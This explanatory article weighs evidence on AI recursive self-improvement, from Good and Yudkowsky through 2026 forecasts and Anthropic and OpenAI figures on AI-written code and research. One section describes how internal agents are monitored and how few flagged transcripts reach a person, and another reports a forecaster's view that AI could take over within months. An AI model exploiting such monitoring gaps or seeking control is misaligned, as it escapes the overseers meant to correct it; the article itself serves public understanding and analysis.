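# Is recursive self-improvement in AI more plausible now than in 2023? The evidence from data, training and hardware

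## What is recursive self-improvement, and what goes into building an AI model?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. For decades, people speculated about it in terms of machines far beyond any that existed. It now also concerns current practice, because AI companies use their own models for a large part of the programming, and some of the research, that goes into the next models. How much this matters depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next one and how long each cycle takes.

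The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). He was wrong about the date, but the argument does not depend on it. The argument does require the design step to repeat, with each system building a more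 capable one. Good left this implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and plausibly with coining it, in work from 2001 onwards. Yudkowsky imagined a "seed AI", a program built to understand and rewrite itself. According to a summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other processes should, once turned on itself, either flatline or "FOOM" (improve at enormous speed). He thought progress at anything like a human pace very unlikely.

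Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the question as one about returns on reinvestment, using a nuclear reactor as an analogy. Physicists write k for the number of new neutrons each neutron produces on average. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. For AI, a k below 1 would mean a "fizzle", in which small gains in ability require exponentially more computing and the process peters out. With k just above 1, AI progress would resemble the world economy, which has long grown by reinvesting what it produces. With k far above 1, an AI system could put its gains directly into improving its own software and hardware, without waiting for new chip factories, and Good's explosion would follow.

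### Three claims under one name

People now use the term for different things. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collected six decades of definitions of this and related ideas. Most of the terms he lists never caught on beyond the publication that coined them. In a research note, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reports that people agree only that the term refers to feedback from what models can do to how models improve. They disagree about how much feedback is enough to count.

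On the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement includes any use of AI to help build the next AI. METR says Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, use the term this way. Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that Musk said in March 2026 that each of his company's Grok models "is built by the one before it", but conceded that the process was not yet fully automated. The computer scientist John Thickstun told them that recursive self-improvement in this sense has gone on for years, since developers use one generation of models to write code for the next. A plainer name for this is AI-assisted development, in which people run the research and AI makes them faster.

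Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a much stricter definition. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark apply the term to a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Such a system would fully automate AI research, and they add that nobody has one yet. But Clark also used the term more loosely in his newsletter that same month, where he distinguished a "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories merely begins to compound.

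METR's third group, in which it names Lambert, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for feedback that makes growth super-exponential, meaning the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the contested term and instead describe self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if computing capacity and human staff stop growing.

The technical literature has the same problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, and complain that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are applied to very different goals, from a model that revises its own answer to a system that conducts AI research. A company can therefore truthfully announce recursive self-improvement in the weaker sense while its audience assumes the stronger one.

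None of the three claims implies the next. For example, AI can speed up much of the research without automating all of it. Amdahl's law, from computing, states that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole would go only ten times faster. Anthropic has met a mild form of this limit. As Claude wrote more code, human review of the code became a bottleneck. Favaro and Clark say the remaining human part is judgement, such as which problems to work on and which results to trust. They suspect that models may acquire judgement too, but that is a separate claim, which faster coding alone does not establish.

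Full automation also covers a wide range. Cunningham's survey includes Ajeya Cotra's scale, which runs from "adequacy", where machines can just barely keep a sector going without people, to "supremacy", where removing the people would raise output. It also includes Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's threshold of 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. A laboratory that had only reached adequacy could run without people but still make slower progress than one with them. Cunningham and colleagues also note that slow adoption or regulation could keep people in the work after AI can match them at equal cost.

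Fully automating AI research might not make progress accelerate, though Good thought it unquestionably would. Imagine a laboratory staffed entirely by AI, with a fixed stock of chips, where each doubling in software efficiency doubles the amount of research the AI staff can do in a month. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, it arrives sooner and progress accelerates. If it needs three times as much, it takes 50% longer and progress slows, even though AI does all the work. The outcome depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. According to studies that Cunningham and colleagues review, ideas in industries from agriculture to semiconductors have become harder to find so quickly that steady progress required ever more research effort. That record doesn't settle the case of AI, where the product itself can do research, but it does leave acceleration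 open to question.

The claims also don't have to come true in order. Acceleration could begin while people still do part of the research, if AI's contribution grows quickly enough, because the definition holds the human staff constant but doesn't require it to be zero. "Intelligence explosion" usually means very rapid growth in capability driven by such a loop. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, as happens in certain equations. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen.

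### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights using data, which includes text, computer code, images and other records. Some of the data comes from the public internet, some is written by paid experts, and a growing share is synthetic, which means other AI models produced it.

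In pre-training, the long first stage, the network works through this material and learns to predict what comes next. The result has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then prepares it for actual tasks. Developers show it examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, in which it practises by trial and error in training environments, which are tasks with an automatic score. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on tasks where a program can verify the answer, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Developers put a harness, or scaffold, around the finished model. This is ordinary software that gives the model tools and organises its work, and developers can change it without any training.

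Before the final training run, developers have to find a recipe for it through experiments, most of which never become a product. Together, these experiments take more computing than the final run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and similar runs, and 10 per cent to final training runs. Other researchers found similar ratios at Chinese companies.

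Favaro and Clark describe two broad kinds of work that people do when building a model. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machinery and monitoring the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. One estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' review puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model.

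Much of the rest goes on chips and the electricity to run them. Researchers call the work these chips do "compute". Training compute makes a model, experiment compute tests ideas, and inference compute runs finished models for customers or for the laboratory itself. An AI model that does research uses inference compute, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more AI researchers and giving them more experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute goes into research, so outsiders can't tell how companies currently divide it.

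Much of what researchers produce improves algorithmic efficiency, which means that developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match the pre-training performance of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### The loops, and how long they take

AI can feed back into this process at several points. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training methods, so the next model is better on the same chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI helps design better chips, so each one does more computing. In the chip-production loop, AI helps make more chips, which ultimately requires more factories and equipment.

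The software loop gets the most attention because it needs no new hardware. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine whether an intelligence explosion could occur with a fixed amount of hardware. If it could, a shortage of chips would not prevent AI from becoming very powerful very quickly. If software progress depends on ever more experiments, the loop also needs better or more chips, which take longer to arrive.

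Better models also lead to further improvement by bringing in revenue, which buys more chips and data for making better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening within AI firms. It can speed up AI progress even if no AI system does any research, so faster progress alone is not evidence that AI is improving AI.

The time a loop takes to go round once, which Ord calls its generation time, matters as well as the loop's strength. Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear reactor shows why. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its neutron output every two minutes. It was that slow only because it depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, generation time differs enormously between data, training and hardware.

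In the data cycle, a model writes or filters training material, or builds practice tasks, and a later model trains on the results. Each cycle therefore takes at least as long as the training run, which lasts months for pre-training and usually less for a round of post-training.

The training cycle runs from an idea for a better method, through experiments and a training run, to a new model that can work on the next idea. Ord estimates that this takes months for improvements to pre-training. A new harness can take effect within seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside it stays the same.

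The hardware cycle is the slowest because new chip designs and factories generally take years. Ord thinks a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades. Forethought also says the software loop has the shortest delays and chip production the longest, and expects them to be automated in that order.

Whether any of these loops has sped up AI depends partly on how progress is measured, and two measures dominate the debate. One is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need to do the work. The measure tracks reliability on a fairly narrow range of computer tasks. As Ord points out, even an infinite horizon would therefore not show that a system equalled people in creativity or in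 learning from few examples.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Its points have no natural unit. Ord warns that, for such measures in general, the same progress can look steady on one reasonable scale and accelerating on another.

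## What did researchers expect in 2023, and how have their estimates moved since?

In 2023 AI helped AI researchers mainly by writing short pieces of code. Anthropic's own history describes staff asking a chatbot for a snippet and copying the answer into a text editor. In late 2023 Claude couldn't look at a photo or search the internet, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it.

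Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best AI systems of 2023 could complete only tasks that take a person seconds, whereas today's complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. "Seconds" may be slightly too low, since Anthropic credits Claude Opus 3, in March 2024, with software tasks of about four minutes, but on either figure no 2023 model could have run a research project.

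AI did produce a few research results in 2023, on narrow problems. In June Google DeepMind published AlphaDev, a system that learned to write sorting routines by playing a game in which it added one processor instruction at a time and scored points for correct, fast programs. Its routines sorted very short lists up to 70% faster and lists of more than 250,000 items about 1.7% faster, and programmers added them to a C++ standard library. In December DeepMind followed with FunSearch, in which a language model proposed short programs, an automatic checker scored them, and the best ones went back to the model as starting points. FunSearch beat the best known solution to one case of the cap set problem, a puzzle in combinatorics. Both systems needed problems whose solutions could be scored automatically, and neither system's results improved the system itself.

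The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues described in October 2023, came closer to recursive self-improvement. They wrote a short program that uses GPT-4 to improve other programs, and then had it improve itself. Later versions were better at improving programs, including on tasks not used in the process. The method didn't work reliably with the weaker GPT-3.5. Zelikman and colleagues said that this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the process changed only the program around GPT-4 and not the model itself.

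### The arguments of 2023

With so little to observe, people argued mostly from models and historical analogies. The most detailed model was Tom Davidson's, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which he wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy in June 2023. He assumed that what AI can do depends on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In his model, as effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including tasks in chip design and AI research, which makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson estimated about a 50% chance that the world would take under three years to get from AI that could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, by value, to AI that could do all of them, and about a 25% chance that it would take under one year. This forecast left the starting date of the transition open.

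OpenAI was already planning to automate alignment research in 2023. In July it announced a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", a system to work on making AI do what people intend. It planned to run this system on a vast amount of compute. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, but disbanded the team within a year. Work on the idea continued elsewhere, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its agents had beaten two human researchers on one alignment problem, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

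In December 2023 OpenAI treated much the same ability as a danger. In its first Preparedness Framework, a policy for judging the risks of new models, it warned that a model able to improve itself could set off a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too fast for people to react to, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts. OpenAI placed fully autonomous AI research in the highest of its four risk levels, giving the example of a model that finds and confirms, on its own, a way to halve the compute needed for training.

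In 2023, the best-known case against an intelligence explosion was still François Chollet's *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence is always specialised for some environment, and that a person's circumstances limit what they achieve at least as much as their brain does. He held that no single human has designed something more intelligent than a human, and that such improvement comes from civilisation as a whole, over generations. He also pointed out that scientific discoveries already yield better tools for making discoveries, yet science seemed to him to advance at a roughly steady rate while the number of scientists grew exponentially. Little of this depends on what the AI systems of the day could do, so their progress since 2023 doesn't refute it. Evidence that ideas get harder to find also supports his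 argument about science.

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed almost 3,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast, which Transformer cites, gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the same question had produced a date of 2060. But AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same world, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that the answers depended more on the wording than on any settled view of the future.

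Neither question asked when AI could build its own successor. The closest item in the survey was a system that could download an open language model and train it further without help. Respondents thought this might be possible as soon as 2028. The best systems now do AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, so they can very probably do this already.

### What researchers said in 2025

By mid-2025, AI companies were selling agents that could write and run code. Ege Erdil, co-founder of a startup that makes training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software tasks on its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that year that AI could be writing all code within a year. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, so Amodei's prediction was closer than Erdil's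 assessment. Erdil also said that fully automating AI research would be vastly harder than automating software tasks, and whether he is right about that is still an open question.

Forecasters went wrong partly because the difficulty of a task depends so much on whether a program can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) revises an earlier forecast that the time horizon on easily checked software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's own tasks. The new estimate is about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies, the estimated horizon is only a third to a half as long as on METR's. The paper also predicts faster progress than its author previously expected, but a forecast based on only one of these kinds of task would vary greatly depending on which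 kind was used.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement.

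Most of the researchers interviewed expected AI to become very good at coding first and at AI research soon afterwards, but they disagreed about what would follow. In 16 of the interviews, researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven brought up compute as a possible limit and five brought up data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with the ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which idea will change the field, so it's unclear how to train a model to do it. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, since much of it amounts to searching through the many settings that affect a model's performance.

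That professor was unusual among the academics. In general, researchers at the frontier companies saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. Interviewees explained this difference in ways that give reasons to doubt either side. Company researchers said they had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out false. Others replied that the companies have investors to impress and that believers are more likely to join them. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one interviewee said that anyone who raises the subject there risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

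Several interviewees named observations that would change their minds. One was a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, which a company researcher estimated was perhaps five doublings away. Anthropic reports that METR has since measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of those doublings have happened. Others wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive, or discover new algorithms.

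These interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions, and others through recommendations. They also asked about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, a low standard that AI had arguably met by the time they published. An interviewee could expect AI to meet it soon and still think AI was decades from building a successor without people.

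### From *AI 2027* to the autumn of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published its estimates often enough for readers to follow them. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In a later note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, though many readers had taken it for their central estimate. Their medians (the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not) were somewhat later.

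In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened so far. Measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put the jump to superintelligence somewhere between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, they expected it to take longer than that, because they thought growth in training compute and research staff would slow. Their forecast was now later than the scenario's. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

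The group also changed its method. It had first used METR's time horizon to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", which it defines as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore came to prefer uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of one means no help, so they subtracted one, estimated how long the remainder takes to double, and extended the trend. Their dates moved slightly earlier.

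Chan and colleagues published their paper in September. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as Davidson, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. Some extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggest that by mid-2028 AI will complete projects that take people months. They say that AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion, though it is probably getting close. They describe the evidence that such an explosion is possible as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

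The signatories' range of backgrounds matters, though two of the companies trying to automate AI research employ some of them. And by Amdahl's law, even if most of the work were automated, the part left to people could still limit how fast research goes.

Anthropic's own forecasts are among the most aggressive. In June 2026 it wrote that, if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 complete tasks that take people weeks. It thought it possible but unlikely that progress would stall because more compute and data don't produce good judgement. It had earlier predicted that "powerful AI", Amodei's term for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but considered this one unlikely to come true.

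### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. As 80,000 Hours points out, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. According to a Romanian news report, Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR also cautioned that AI can't yet make major contributions to the key stages of training entirely on its own.

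Few forecasters had expected such a large speed-up so soon. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial one. The AI Futures Project calculated that, if METR was right, AI alone had multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

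The group revised its dates within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance to the much broader claim that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

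They reached these dates by several routes. Extending the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) gave the third quarter of 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI handles pointed to late 2027, and what staff say about their own speed pointed to mid-2028. A simple model of Davidson's puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate for November, which gave a median of February 2027. The dates were later when it also required those futures to match a smaller speed-up in May. Most of these methods start from the same few numbers about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that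 any would overturn the conclusion.

Other forecasters also moved their estimates earlier, but often for different events. In October 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture all of a star's energy. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. He thinks many of those who changed their minds in November had ignored what the companies had been saying for months.

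Karthik Tadepalli moved the other way, growing less comfortable with METR's findings after publishing an explainer that largely endorsed them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that Anthropic has probably also given its researchers far more compute for experiments, since more productive researchers can make better use of it. If so, AI's share of the speed-up would be smaller than METR thinks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also argues that the forecasts are too aggressive, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than projected.

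Tadepalli's other objection would hold even if all of METR's numbers were correct. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research at one company, where researchers get quick feedback from code and experiments. Developers may need data from other fields to get from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field, and that data could be slow to collect. The AI Futures Project treats this step as another milestone that will come sooner as AI research speeds up. People who expect superintelligence to take decades usually disagree about this step, and METR's investigation offers no evidence about it.

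## How much of the work of AI research do AI systems do inside the laboratories?

AI companies have published their own figures on how much of their research AI does. Some count lines of code or tasks, while others measure how often an agent succeeds or how much faster staff believe they work. Nearly all of these figures rose steeply in 2026, but none directly measures how much sooner a better model arrives, which is what matters for a feedback loop.

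### Who writes the code

The most detailed figure on code comes from Anthropic, which credits Claude with more than 80% of the code its staff were merging into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be too low because the software that traces who wrote each line misses some of Claude's work, and some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude came from other automatic tools.

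Google has given a figure of 75% for new code. Its programmers also maintain a search engine, a phone operating system and much else, so this figure is less informative about AI research. The two percentages count different things, so nobody can use them to rank the companies. Neither percentage measures how much people contributed to the code that AI wrote. A line counts as Claude's whether Claude worked out the design or carried out an engineer's detailed instructions.

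The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if Claude wrote all of it, only an eighth would replace what people used to write. The rest is additional, and it's not obvious that it's worth as much as the old code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code.

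Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service for software developers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes may well have been worth making, but they saved the company four years of work only if someone would otherwise have made them.

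Anthropic judges the quality of Claude's code mainly by the opinions of its staff, who don't all agree. Many think the code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude also reviews proposed changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic ran this review on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

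### Who does the research

Writing code is only part of AI research, so in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3, where it "collaborates", it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution with no person involved.

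In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development on this scale, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, so most of the work was still collaboration under close human direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Some headlines said that Claude "drives" a quarter of Anthropic's research, which leaves out the human supervision.

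Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic relied on its own product to grade that product's contribution. The method may also miss work that leaves few written traces, such as a conversation in which two researchers abandon a bad idea.

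The jump from under 1% to 26% is partly a result of how the scale works. A task counts only once it reaches AL4, so even a small move from the top of AL3 to the bottom of AL4 makes it count in full. If Claude improved moderately at many similar tasks at once, a large share of them could cross that line within a few months. The rise is still good evidence that researchers now give Claude much longer stretches of work, from instructions to results, than they did in the winter. But it doesn't show that Claude's contribution to progress grew 26-fold, or that Claude now accounts for a quarter of that progress.

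Human supervision is also more limited than it may seem. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These checks look for dangerous behaviour, not research mistakes, and the staff who start the agents presumably see what they produce. But with so many agents running, people probably can't follow most of the steps the agents take to get there.

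OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who maintain the computing systems.

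These figures measure inputs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent's hours count the same whether it does a person's day of work in one hour or runs all night on an approach that its user discards in the morning.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using Epoch AI's list of six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they produced more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. Planning would look small by this measure whoever did it, because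 a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. But OpenAI says separately that people still set its research priorities.

One of OpenAI's observations is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's rating of the agents. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have moved. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers seem to be getting help from agents that they used to get from colleagues.

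### How often agents succeed without help

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code completes the tasks its staff give it, since the amount of work given to agents doesn't show how much they finish. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

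Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. That is a fairly strict standard, but a Claude judge could miss the same errors as the Claude model it is judging and accept a wrong answer that a specialist would reject. The mix of tasks also changes over time, as Anthropic acknowledges. Researchers who have learned what Claude does well may give it more tasks of that kind, which would raise the success rate even if Claude stayed the same.

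OpenAI's results on its own researchers' tasks are less impressive. The company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person, whether the agent succeeded and whether the user had to step in. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. The companies' success rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic would not count a session as successful if the user had to correct Claude, while OpenAI counts such tasks as successes and reports the interventions separately.

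In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Almost a year earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set a deadline of September 2026. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system can qualify even if it needs help with most tasks that take half a day. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which people would also supervise.

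Naam reads OpenAI's data as a sign that AI research is far harder for AI than the standard tests suggest. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimates that over the first seven months of 2026 they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the result for July alone was similar. On METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% at about three hours. Naam also used a rule of thumb from Epoch AI to convert ECI scores into time horizons. This gave about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long as on the company's own research tasks.

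This kind of unreliability is a bigger problem in long projects. An agent that got each step right 86% of the time and never repaired a mistake would complete a project of ten short steps 22% of the time. Agents do repair many of their mistakes, so the real figure would be higher. But fully automated AI research would involve far more than ten steps, and many of them would take much longer than 15 minutes.

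Still, 15 minutes probably underestimates what the agents could do. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic check, while a researcher's request often depends on things a colleague would know and the agent doesn't. A researcher may also step in because they have changed their mind, or because giving a quick hint is faster than waiting. Naam counts all of these interventions as failures to work alone, but the agent might have succeeded anyway. He says the comparison isn't like for like. Redwood Research estimates a much smaller gap, with horizons on AI companies' everyday tasks a third to a half as long as on METR's. OpenAI's data are best read as showing how long its researchers can reliably leave an agent alone, and by that standard people were still closely involved in the summer of 2026.

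### Why more activity doesn't mean as much more progress

Staff have also estimated how much AI increases their output. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much. Limiting the question to those projects should exclude extra jobs that people take on only because AI makes them easy. Anthropic still expected the real gain to be somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

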